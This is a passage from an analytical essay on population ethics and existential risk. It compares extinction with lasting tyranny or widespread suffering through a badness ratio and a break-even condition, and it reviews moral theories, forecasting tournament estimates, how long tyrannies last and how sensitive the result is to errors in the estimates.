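| Total utilitarianism: all lives count equally | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Only people now alive count | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Future lives count only if they are not worth living | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |
| Each future life counts by how far it is above or below +16 | 808 | 692 | 0.86 |
| Each future life counts by how far it is above or below −60 | 1,720 | −220 | −0.13 |
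| All lives count, with suffering weighted 5 times | 600 | 4,500 | 7.5 |
| All lives count, with suffering weighted 10 times | 100 | 9,500 | 95 |

Everyone in this case agrees about what would happen, but they value it so differently that r ranges from below zero to 95.

**Total utilitarianism.** Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so r depends on the size of the two futures as much as on how people live in them. The table assumes the two futures are the same size. If good survival instead had even a 1% chance of leading to Bostrom's 10³⁴ years of human life, g would be at least 10³². A thousand-year tyranny over eight billion people, at −0.5 per person per year, would total about −4 × 10¹². Then r is practically 0, and the tyranny is hardly worse than extinction. For a total utilitarian, r is large only if the worse outcome also fills much of space, or if its victims suffer far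 more intensely than happy people enjoy themselves.

Animals complicate the calculation, because human extinction would leave most of them alive. Mogensen notes that wild vertebrate species on land have declined by an average of 28% in forty years. Whether this decline counts against humanity depends on whether those animals have lives worth living. The same question arises for the nearly nine billion chickens that American farmers raised for meat in 2007, and the writers he cites disagree about the answer. Suppose farming and its effects subtract 200 from the value of each future in the table. Then g falls to 800, w rises to 700, and r increases from 0.5 to 0.875.

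Mogensen discusses a variant that ranks outcomes first by "higher" goods, such as autonomy and understanding, using lower pleasures and pains only to break ties. On this variant, no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh the best human lives. A tyranny that caused only lower pains would then have an r of effectively 0, though one that seriously damaged the higher goods could still have a large r.

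**Person-affecting views.** On these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad only for those it kills. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan identifies a mistake, which Derek Parfit had exposed, in the argument that we should therefore risk extinction to protect future people from suffering under a tyranny. A worldwide tyranny would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually nobody would be alive who would have existed without it. If those people have lives worth living, living under the tyranny is not worse for them than never being born.

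The appeal to future people's interests therefore works only when their lives would not be worth living. McMahan also uses Parfit's point against person-affecting views. Suppose a policy gives people a small benefit now but permanently lowers the quality of later lives, while leaving those lives worth living. Because the policy changes who is born, it isn't worse for anyone, yet it seems clearly wrong.

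**The procreation asymmetry** is the view that miserable future lives count against an outcome but happy ones do not count for it. If it is right, r grows the longer the tyranny lasts. In the table, g stays at 40 however long good survival lasts, but w rises with every generation that lives under the tyranny. After 10,000 years, r would be 125 instead of 12.5.

McMahan rejects the asymmetry. He argues that if bringing a miserable person into existence harms her, then bringing a happy person into existence benefits her, and he finds it implausible that we have no moral reason to benefit people. Someone who replies that benefits matter less than harms accepts a smaller r, because happy future lives then add something to g.

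Mogensen has a different reason to distrust the figure of 12.5, which depends on assuming that an extra happy life has exactly zero value. On that assumption, if a world contains one person with a lifetime welfare of 5, adding a second person at 5 would leave it exactly as good as before, and so would adding the same person at 6. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, even though the second is better for the added person and no worse for the other. Defenders of the asymmetry would do better to hold that adding a happy life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

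This has a surprising consequence. Call the world with one person at 5 the small world. Suppose we add two people, both at 1. By the asymmetry, the small world is not better than the result. Now suppose the two added people are at −1 and 5 instead. The total is higher by 2, which looks like an improvement, so the small world can't be better than this result either, even though the result includes a life not worth living. The philosopher John Broome calls this neutrality "greedy", because adding a happy life can swallow up something bad.

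So the asymmetry does not by itself make a peaceful extinction better than a mostly happy future. But happy lives can keep good things from making an outcome better in the same way, so a defender of the asymmetry may be unable to call good survival better than extinction, in which case g has no definite value. She could still say that a tyranny in which nearly everyone's life was not worth living would be worse than extinction, but not by how much in units of g.

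**Critical-level views.** On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare is above some level, usually a positive one. This avoids the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. But it also implies that an outcome can be worse than extinction even if everyone in it is glad to be alive. If the level were 16, for example, a regime whose subjects had a lifetime welfare of 10 would be worse than extinction. So would a future in which operators copied emulated human minds for an hour's work and then deleted the copies, since such short lives could hardly reach the level.

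Average utilitarians judge outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Mogensen explains that when the existing population is very large, this works roughly like a critical level set at that population's average. Most lives in history have been those of wild animals, and if most lives have been miserable, the level could be negative. In the row with −60, the tyranny's subjects are miserable but less so than the average, so their lives count as an improvement and the tyranny ranks above extinction.

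Parfit imagined a similar case in which parents in a hell create children who will suffer slightly less than they do. Most philosophers find it absurd to call this good, but members of the public are less sure. In a study by Mogensen and colleagues, people tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised average welfare when they compared concrete populations, but rated doing so as mildly bad when asked in the abstract, with a mean of 3.31 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

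**Suffering-focused views.** These views give more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. If suffering has a weight of k, a year of good survival in the table is worth 1.1 − 0.1k and a year under the tyranny is worth 0.5 − k. Raising k makes the tyranny look worse and good survival look less good, so r rises quickly. When k reaches 11, good survival is worth nothing and r is undefined. At any higher weight, good survival is worse than extinction.

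Prioritarians think that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, which implies a mild version of this view. They give more weight to a life at −40 than to a life at +40, so their r is higher than the total utilitarian's.

Absolute priority means that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering, or for suffering beyond some severity. The gamble is then unacceptable at any p below 1, and 320 of Alexander's readers gave this answer. If only extreme suffering has this priority and good survival contains none, any reduction in the probability of such suffering would justify any increase in extinction risk, even a reduction from one in a billion to one in two billion. But any realistic good future would contain some extreme suffering, because a few people will be tortured or burned in accidents. Good survival is then itself worse than extinction, unless extinction would leave even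 more such suffering among animals.

**Perfectionism.** For perfectionists, what matters is achieving excellence in art, science, politics and so on. Mogensen reports an argument that excellence has no negative counterpart of the kind that pain is to pleasure, because nobody can develop a human capacity to a degree below zero. If that is right and we add up achievements, even the bleakest tyranny scores at least 0, and r lies between −1 and 0 as long as the tyranny achieves less than good survival would.

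The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks it more plausible to average achievements than to add them. Some artists' careers would have been better if they had retired earlier, and the same might be true of a species. On an averaging view, the comfortable, mindless society of *Brave New World* could be worse than extinction because it lowers humanity's average, even though its people hardly suffer. A free but mediocre future would also lower the average, so an averaging perfectionist cannot assume that g is positive.

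**Valuing humanity itself.** Some philosophers think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as a great painting is. Suppose this adds 200 to any future in which humans survive. In the total utilitarian case, g becomes 1,200, w becomes 300, and r falls to 0.25. Mogensen doubts the bonus would apply to every future, because this attitude is appropriate only towards things that are valuable on the whole. Robert Nozick thought humanity had already lost its claim to this attitude through the Holocaust. A defender might then apply the bonus to good survival but not to the tyranny, which gives an r of 500/1,200, or about 0.42.

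**Liberty, dignity and justice.** Giving special weight to liberty can raise or lower r, depending on whether oppression is regarded as an evil or only as the absence of a good. People who give liberty this weight often assume that it makes r large. Suppose that a free year is better than an unfree one by 1, on top of the welfare in the table. If each unfree year carries a penalty of 1, w rises to 1,500 and r is 1.5. If each free year carries a bonus of 1 instead, g rises to 2,000 and r is 0.25. Freedom is better than tyranny by the same amount in both cases, but the comparison with extinction changes because extinction contains neither freedom nor oppression. Similarly, dignity makes the tyranny worse than extinction only if degrading people is bad in itself, and not merely the loss of something that the dead also lack.

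Mogensen suggests that justice may matter only as the avoidance of injustice. If so, any future with people in it has negative value in terms of justice, because it will contain some injustice. He quotes John Rawls's remark that an injustice is tolerable only if it prevents a greater one. Someone who gave avoiding injustice absolute priority when ranking outcomes would have to prefer extinction even to a future in which humanity survives and does well. Someone who values liberty and wants to defend the trade-off must accept that other goods can outweigh some loss of liberty.

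### The world destruction argument

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart raised the best-known objection to suffering-focused views. He criticized negative utilitarianism, which holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. (The view comes from remarks by Karl Popper, who later rejected this reading of them.) Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would suffer at some point if they went on living, negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would make the world better.

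One reply to Smart's argument is that the end of humanity would not end the suffering of animals and might not even reduce the total, as Mogensen points out, citing Simon Knutsson (2019). Smart partly anticipated this, since he described the person with the weapon as a saviour of the animals too. To meet the objection, the weapon would have to destroy every creature that can suffer, and negative utilitarians do seem committed to welcoming that. The objection matters more for real extinction risks than for Smart's thought experiment, because an engineered pandemic, for example, would probably leave most wild animals alive.

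Knutsson's main reply, in "The World Destruction Argument", is that rival theories have the same problem. A total utilitarian who looks only at outcomes ought to kill everyone if they could replace them with a happier population. This is a good answer to a critic who prefers total utilitarianism, but not to someone who finds both conclusions monstrous.

Defenders can also hold that an empty world would be better but that it is still impermissible to kill people to bring it about. This would explain why using the weapon is wrong. But many people would still think it a terrible loss if everyone died painlessly in a natural disaster, where nobody is killed by anyone else. They therefore object partly to the claim that an empty world would be better, and a ban on killing does not answer that objection.

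A more practical reply is that attempts to destroy the world would probably fail and leave the survivors worse off. This is a strong reason not to try, but it does not apply to Smart's example, in which success is stipulated.

How much the objection matters for r depends on the weight given to suffering. In the invented case, it applies only above a weight of 11, where good survival becomes worse than extinction. Someone who uses a weight of 5 would never use the weapon to prevent good survival. She might approve of using it if the tyranny were certain, but so might a total utilitarian. Mogensen says that any minimally plausible moral outlook must prefer extinction if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible. The objection is therefore a strong one against giving suffering absolute priority, but much weaker against the view that some futures would be worse than extinction.

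### The freedom to choose death

McMahan argues, as part of a case against nuclear deterrence, that even if most people would rather die than live under a tyranny, this would not make Soviet domination worse than nuclear destruction. People who preferred death to domination could still choose it, while a nuclear war would leave no choice to those who preferred to live. He adds that people who consider domination worse than destruction usually do so in the name of liberty, but their ranking ignores what others would choose.

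The effect on r can be large. Suppose 60% of people would value a year under the regime at −1 and the other 40% at +0.5. The average is −0.4, which makes the regime worse than extinction. If everyone in the first group could die immediately and painlessly, each would score 0 instead of −1, and the average would rise to +0.2. One of Alexander's readers similarly wrote that he would try a lifetime of working sixteen hours a day as a cashier because he could always stop and be euthanized.

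The result depends on how freely people can end their lives. In the example, the regime is again no better than extinction if it keeps a third of the unwilling group alive by force, because 0.6 × 1/3 × 1 cancels the 0.2. A regime that needs workers has a motive to do that, and it could also punish the families of those who end their lives. Even without force, many people would endure a life they found worse than death because their children or parents depended on them. And people suffer before they decide to die, so the score for those who do is somewhat below 0.

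McMahan was writing about the Soviet Union. He thought most people under Soviet rule found life worth living, and he did not expect Soviet domination to last forever. The brain scans that Caplan imagines under stable totalitarianism could detect a wish to die as easily as a wish to rebel.

The argument is weakest when someone creates victims to make them suffer, or makes them suffer to get work out of them. Greta, the copied mind in the *Black Mirror* example, exists on a device that her operator controls and she cannot switch off. Giving such minds a right to end their own existence would help only if the operator could not replace them. If he started a new copy whenever an old one ended its existence, as many minds would be suffering at any moment as before.

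Half of McMahan's point still holds in that case. A future with a vast number of such victims might also contain a vast number of people who wanted to go on living, and extinction would take that choice away from all of them. Whether their lives could make up for the victims' suffering is again the question about r, and we can't answer it by pointing to what the victims chose, because they had no exit.

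## What evidence there is for the probabilities

Someone who has settled on a badness ratio still needs the added extinction risk, ε, and the averted risk, δ, to use the break-even condition. Researchers rarely estimate either, and usually estimate how likely extinction or tyranny is overall. Those estimates put a ceiling on δ, because an option can't avert more of a risk than there is. If the worse outcome has a 0.5% chance of happening this century, a perfect defence against it averts half a percentage point of risk. Even at r = 9, that justifies less than five percentage points of added extinction risk.

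### Forecasts of extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams, and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasons. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

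Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, since a wrong forecast about 2100 won't embarrass anyone soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Feedback could take more than a week, people wrote their notes in a hurry, and 51% of the experts dropped out (against 19% of the superforecasters).

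About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already take a danger seriously are more likely to study it, so the experts' estimates may be higher because of what they know or because they were already worried when they chose the subject.

The forecasts scored so far give little reason to trust one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both overestimated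 progress in green technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-run risk, so the scores are no reason to trust either the 1% or the 6% estimate over the other. The superforecasters' larger error on AI weakens any argument for low risk that relied on slow progress, but it doesn't show that fast progress is deadly.

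The form of the question can greatly affect people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still change their estimates by a factor of 1,000.

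A single total also hides disagreement about causes. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Ord's guesses in *The Precipice*, which cover existential catastrophe over about a century, were 10%, 0.1% and about 3%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, while Ord thought it was about a thirtieth as dangerous. Estimating how a particular weapon or treaty would affect extinction risk requires the figure for the relevant cause, and the forecasts for individual causes are less reliable than the total suggests.

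*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) runs into this problem when weighing the benefits of faster science against the dangers. It uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the annual risk of extinction during a coming period of danger, and the experts' figure is 143 times as high as the superforecasters'. Someone who expects humanity to have more than a century of prosperity ahead would probably reject faster science if the experts were right. The author prefers the superforecasters' estimates but claims no expertise in the dangers themselves.

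Some larger surveys have been done, but only about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The survey organisation AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 people's answers. These experts' answers also depended on the wording of the question. They gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for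 the automation of every occupation.

The question about AI has a worse defect when the choice is between extinction and tyranny, because it asks for a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% might mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. Disempowerment could be anything from a comfortable life without influence to an outcome worse than extinction. The break-even condition requires a separate probability for each outcome, and nobody can work those out from the total.

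Individuals' estimates are easier to find, but they rest on even less evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of AI "doom" from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and warns that people mean different things by the word. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the probability of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. That same month, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

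The newest panel forecasts, from May and June 2026, are for a catastrophe short of extinction, the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. The chance of extinction depends on what share of these catastrophes would kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' medians were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, which implies a share of 30%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%, which implies 11%. Multiplying 15% by these shares gives a 4.5% or 1.7% chance of extinction. These estimates are rough, because they mix two panels and divide one median by another, but both fall within the 2022 tournament's range of 1% to 6%.

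### The chance of a lasting tyranny or an s-risk

The usual estimate for stable totalitarianism comes from Caplan (2008), *The totalitarian threat*. He gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He repeats the estimate in a post on the economics site Econlib, where he admits to "complexity and guesswork". He adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over it, and that readers who fear for their own futures because of his chapter are taking him too seriously.

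A 5% risk over a thousand years, if spread evenly, is about 0.5% per century, the ceiling on δ in the example above. But if the technology that could make a regime permanent arrives in the next hundred years, most of the risk may come soon afterwards.

80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Caplan calculated their figure from data, and the two figures cover different outcomes. Caplan's includes a regime that lasts 1,500 years and then falls, which 80,000 Hours would not count, so they may disagree less about the future than the figures suggest.

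Caplan's warning about world government makes δ hard to separate from ε. He thinks fascism and communism both grew out of the idea that the world faced a grave danger, which only great sacrifices under total control could overcome. Fear of engineered pandemics or climate change could have the same effect in future. If he is right, an option that visibly raises the danger of extinction may also make people readier to accept a tyranny, and its defender has to subtract that added risk of tyranny from the risk she hopes to avert.

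The 2026 panel's forecasts are closer to collective evidence, but they concern a much milder outcome. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on a standard index. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expects about the same number in 2040, but gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight will have joined them if AI progress is rapid. Authoritarian governments are not all totalitarian, four of them would not make a world government, and countries that lose democracy sometimes regain it. The forecast therefore covers only a possible early step towards a world tyranny.

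Estimates of s-risks are scarcer and are not based on any record of similar events. Rowlett, for example, invented the hazards in his model. An estimate would have to multiply several guesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity survives to settle space, a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, a 30% chance that somebody creates them in vast numbers, and a 10% chance that most of them then suffer severely. The product is 0.75%. If we halve each guess, it falls to about 0.05%.

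In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz do not consider space settlement (if humanity survives) or digital sentience unlikely. They suggest that people might create sentient digital minds as workers, for experiments or for entertainment. The precedent of factory farming is a reason not to set the last guess near zero, but it doesn't establish whether the figure should be 1% or 50%.

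### How long tyrannies last

No totalitarian regime has lasted anywhere near a thousand years. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Khmer Rouge government under four. The Soviet Union lasted 69, but its rulers had loosened their control long before the end. Less ambitious autocracies have lasted longer (the Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries), though they interfered far less in ordinary life and always had rivals.

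Caplan points to loss of faith under later leaders, which Khrushchev's retreat from Stalin's methods illustrates, and to defeat in war, which ended Hitler's regime. North Korea doesn't fit his account of succession well. The regime dates from 1948 and has survived two transfers of power from father to son, despite having a much richer and freer neighbour. A change of leader and an unfavourable comparison with a neighbour can weaken a totalitarian state, but they don't always do so.

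A world government would remove the threat of foreign armies, though not of civil war. Drugs that extended a ruler's life would postpone the succession, but his colleagues could still murder him. Brain scans would keep doubters out of the party only as long as the scanner operators stayed loyal. 80,000 Hours and Ord, whom it quotes, point out that technology also helps rebels, through the internet, encrypted messages and mobile phones. Ord thinks the balance between freedom and control might hold or even shift towards freedom, but he sees a credible chance of it shifting towards control. No regime has had the new tools long enough to test this.

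For a totalitarian regime to be likely to last a thousand years, technology would have to greatly reduce its annual risk of collapse. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts a century on average, longer than any totalitarian state so far, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If technology removed one of three equally dangerous causes of collapse, the annual risk would drop to 0.67%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 800. The annual risk would have to fall to 0.23% for a 10% chance, and to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the original risk, for a 90% chance.

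That argument against permanence assumes we know the annual risk. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the historical pattern will continue and thinks there is a 10% chance that new technology will cut the annual risk to 0.01%. Her overall probability that the regime lasts a thousand years is then about 9%. Nearly all of that comes from her doubt about whether history is still a guide, a doubt that the record of past regimes can do little to reduce.

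The chance that a regime is permanent has a large effect on w. In the earlier example, 99 good centuries were worth 99, and a regime that ruled for one of them reduced the total to 93. If the regime never falls, every century is worth −5 and the total is −495. When a world regime takes power and may or may not be permanent, the value of that outcome is the average of 93 and −495, weighted by their probabilities.

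| Chance that the regime is permanent | Average value of a takeover | Badness ratio r | Extinction risk worth accepting per point of takeover risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | −0.94 | 0.06 points |
| 10% | 34 | −0.35 | 0.65 points |
| 50% | −201 | 2.0 | 3.0 points |
| 90% | −436 | 4.4 | 5.4 points |

If the regime has a 10% chance of lasting, a takeover is still better than extinction on average. At 90% it is far worse, and the two are equal at about 16%. Option A adds three points of extinction risk to avert two points of tyranny risk. At 10%, the most extinction risk worth adding is 1.3 points, so A is not justified. At 90% the limit is 10.8 points, and A is well within it. Two people who agree about how cruel the regime would be and how likely it is to take power could still disagree about A because one of them expects the regime to fall.

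A calculation can easily count permanence twice, once in the probability and once in the value of the outcome. Caplan's 5% covers only regimes that last at least a thousand years, so a person who uses it as the probability should give the outcome the full value of a lasting tyranny. If she uses the average from the table as the value, she needs the probability of any worldwide totalitarian takeover, lasting or not, which must be at least as high as the probability of a lasting one.

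### Whether survival is good on average

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin their case for a positive g with the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in lives that are not worth living, and nobody knows whether wild animals have good lives on the whole. Combining these facts requires deciding how much a chicken or a beetle counts compared with a human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that a civilization like ours that spreads through space has positive expected value if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative expected value if the weight is the square root of that number. (If a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, the square root makes the human count a thousand times as much as the insect, rather than a million times.) They conclude that extrapolating from today leaves the sign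 unclear.

Their main argument is that powerful people in the future will probably spend far more on creating happy minds than on creating miserable ones. Such people will probably share some of the values we would hold after careful thought, or care about things that we neither like nor dislike. It would be a strange coincidence if they wanted exactly what we think terrible. Even if most of them are indifferent to powerless beings, the deliberate efforts of the few who care could outweigh the harm that the others cause by accident.

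Critics can accept that few people will want suffering and still expect a lot of it. Farmers who keep hens in cages don't want them to suffer, and factory farming grew in the same century as concern for animals. Misery may also be easier to produce than whatever people value most. Constant pain is enough to make a life terrible, but on many views constant pleasure isn't enough to make one excellent. Suppose future people put twenty times as many resources into creating good lives as into creating bad ones, whether or not they create the bad ones deliberately. If a unit of resources spent on bad lives does thirty times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good, the harm outweighs the good.

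No observation bears directly on either ratio. The case for a positive g is fairly persuasive against futures in which somebody sets out to maximize suffering. It is much less persuasive against futures in which suffering is a by-product, because those require only indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves claim only that space settlement seems positive on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of welfare-based moral views, and that strongly suffering-focused views could make it negative.

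A common response is that humanity should survive now and decide later. Our descendants will know more than we do. If they find that settling space would do more harm than good, they can stay on Earth, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

But the choice is worth keeping only if the people who inherit it would use it well. They would need good values, good judgement, the will to give up any profit from expansion, and enough coordination to stop any single group from expanding on its own. A civilization like that would probably have treated its members decently anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not give up expansion.

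Suppose there is a 60% chance that careful people control the future and settling space is good (+10), a 10% chance that careful people control it but settlement would be bad (−10), and a 30% chance that rulers who don't care control it and make settlement bad (−10). If settlement happens regardless, the expected value is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. If the careful people can call off a bad settlement, for a value of 0, the expected value rises to 3. The loss of 3 from the uncaring rulers remains because they could also call off settlement but don't.

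Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already conceded this weakness, which critics of work on extinction risk emphasize. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9, option value adds 0.07. The two sides therefore differ mainly over g. Option value is also a reason to avoid a permanent tyranny, because its subjects would lose the power to choose, as they would in an extinction.

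Another argument for survival, which should appeal most to people who expect a bad future, is that something worse might replace us. If humans died out, another species from Earth, aliens, or an AI that humans had built might settle the same part of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to share fewer of our values and so to do worse by our standards. But they would have to do much worse to change a pessimist's mind. If human settlement is worth −10 and there is a 20% chance that somebody else would replace us, survival is better only if their settlement would be worth less than −50. We know of only one technological species, so we have little evidence for estimating either the chance of replacement or the value of what would follow.

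### How far an action moves the probabilities

The evidence is usually weakest on how much a particular action would change each risk. The 2026 panel comes closest to providing such evidence. Its median expert puts the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The ε of a policy that speeds up AI would be smaller than this eight-point gap, because the policy would only make rapid progress more likely. If it raised the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 45%, for example, it would add 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and less to the risk of extinction, since only some of these catastrophes would kill everyone.

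Even the 0.4 depends on the assumption that the speed of progress itself causes the extra deaths. A world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how much its governments trust each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's written reasons include the causal explanation that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, but nobody can test this by observing the same century with both fast and slow progress.

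There is not even a conditional forecast of this kind for measures against tyranny. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether more surveillance would prevent enough catastrophes to justify its danger to political freedom, and it knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism. A defender of a protective measure can only multiply guesses. She might take Caplan's figure of about 0.5% per century, suppose her measure targets a route to world tyranny that accounts for a fifth of that risk, and give the measure an even chance of working. δ is then 0.05 percentage points. Even if she thinks tyranny very bad (r = 9), she should accept no more than half a percentage point of extinction risk in return.

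Whether the measure stays under that limit may depend on which group in the 2022 tournament she believes. Suppose it raises the existing risk of extinction by a tenth. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the superforecasters' 1% but 0.6 points to the experts' 6%, so the measure is worth it only on the superforecasters' estimate.

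## How the answer changes when the estimates are wrong

Every figure in the break-even condition is partly a guess, so it helps to know how wrong each guess can be before the verdict changes. Suppose a risky option adds one percentage point of extinction risk (ε = 1) and lowers the risk of the worse outcome by half a point (δ = 0.5), and the badness ratio r is 3. The limit on added extinction risk is δ(1 + r) = 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, so the option passes.

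### Changing one estimate at a time

In the table, one estimate changes by a factor of ten in either direction while the other two stay where they were.

| Estimate | Starting value | Divided by ten | Multiplied by ten | Value at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added extinction risk, ε | 1 point | Accept (0.1 against a limit of 2) | Reject (10 against 2) | 2 points |
| Averted risk, δ | 0.5 points | Reject (1 against 0.2) | Accept (1 against 20) | 0.25 points |
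| Badness ratio, r | 3 | Reject (1 against 0.65) | Accept (1 against 15.5) | 1 |

A tenfold error is plausible here. Ord's guess at the risk from engineered pathogens was about 300 times the superforecasters' figure, although his covers a somewhat wider class of disaster.

Doubling ε or halving δ produces a tie, but r has to fall to a third of its starting value to do the same. The limit is less sensitive to r because of the 1 in the formula, which keeps the limit at half a point even when r = 0.

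Smaller errors can also change the answer when they occur together. If ε is really 1.3, δ is 0.4 and r is 2.2, the limit is 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28 points and the option narrowly fails. It would have passed with any one or two of these errors. A table that changes one estimate at a time can't show this, so a defender of the option should also try setting every estimate at once to the least favourable value she finds believable.

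δ is the most fragile of the three. It is a small difference between two larger probabilities, both uncertain. Suppose the half point comes from estimates that the worse outcome has a 3% chance without the risky option and a 2.5% chance with it. If the true figures are 2.8% and 2.7%, each estimate was off by less than 10%, but δ is only 0.1 and the option fails. If they are 2.7% and 2.8%, δ is negative. The option then makes both disasters more likely, and a higher r counts against it.

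Errors that affect both estimates equally do less damage. If both estimates were twice as high as they should be, correcting them would halve δ but not change its sign. The dangerous errors are about what the option does. For example, a measure against tyranny might frighten people into accepting tyranny, as Caplan's warning suggests.

ε is also a difference between two probabilities. But people usually call an option risky because they can see how it might kill everyone, so they seldom doubt the sign of ε.

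An estimate of δ = 0.5 can hide doubt about whether a measure would reduce the risk of tyranny or increase it. Suppose someone thinks the measure has a 60% chance of cutting that risk by 1.5 points and a 40% chance of raising it by one point. Her average is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the option passes. If she puts both chances at 50%, the average falls to 0.25, the break-even value. Finding out whether the measure would backfire would then help her far more than another argument about how bad tyranny is.

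### Averages and unlikely extremes

Someone unsure about r can put its average into the break-even condition, but a value she thinks unlikely may largely determine that average. Suppose she gives 90% credence to r = 0.1 and 10% to r = 100. The average is 0.09 + 10 = 10.09. With δ at half a point, the limit is about 5.5 points of added extinction risk, so an option that adds one point passes. Yet at r = 0.1, which she thinks is nine times as likely as r = 100, the limit is 0.55 points and the option fails.

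Even a credence of about 0.9% in r = 100, rather than 10%, would bring her average to 1, where the options tie. The size of the extreme value matters just as much as her credence in it. If she replaces 100 with 1,000, the limit rises from 5.5 points to about 50. In the standard gamble, a ratio of 100 corresponds roughly to demanding a 99% chance of good survival, and a ratio of 1,000 to demanding 99.9%.

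This isn't necessarily a mistake. A homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely still has good reason to buy insurance. A decision-maker who used the median instead (0.1 in this case) would ignore the higher value completely, even if her credence in it rose to 49%.

The average of r is the right number to use only if r and δ vary independently. They may not, because the outcomes with the highest r may also be the hardest to prevent. Suppose the measure averts nothing when r is 100 and 0.556 points when r is 0.1. The average δ is still 0.5 and the average r is still about 10, but the correct limit is the average of δ(1 + r), which is 0.9 × 0.556 × 1.1 = 0.55 points. Multiplying the average δ by 1 plus the average r would give a limit about ten times too high.

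### Uncertainty between moral theories

Averaging r also assumes that good survival has the same value in every case. That is reasonable if she is uncertain about facts, such as how cruel a regime would be. But if she is unsure which moral theory is true, there may be no common unit for comparing value across theories.

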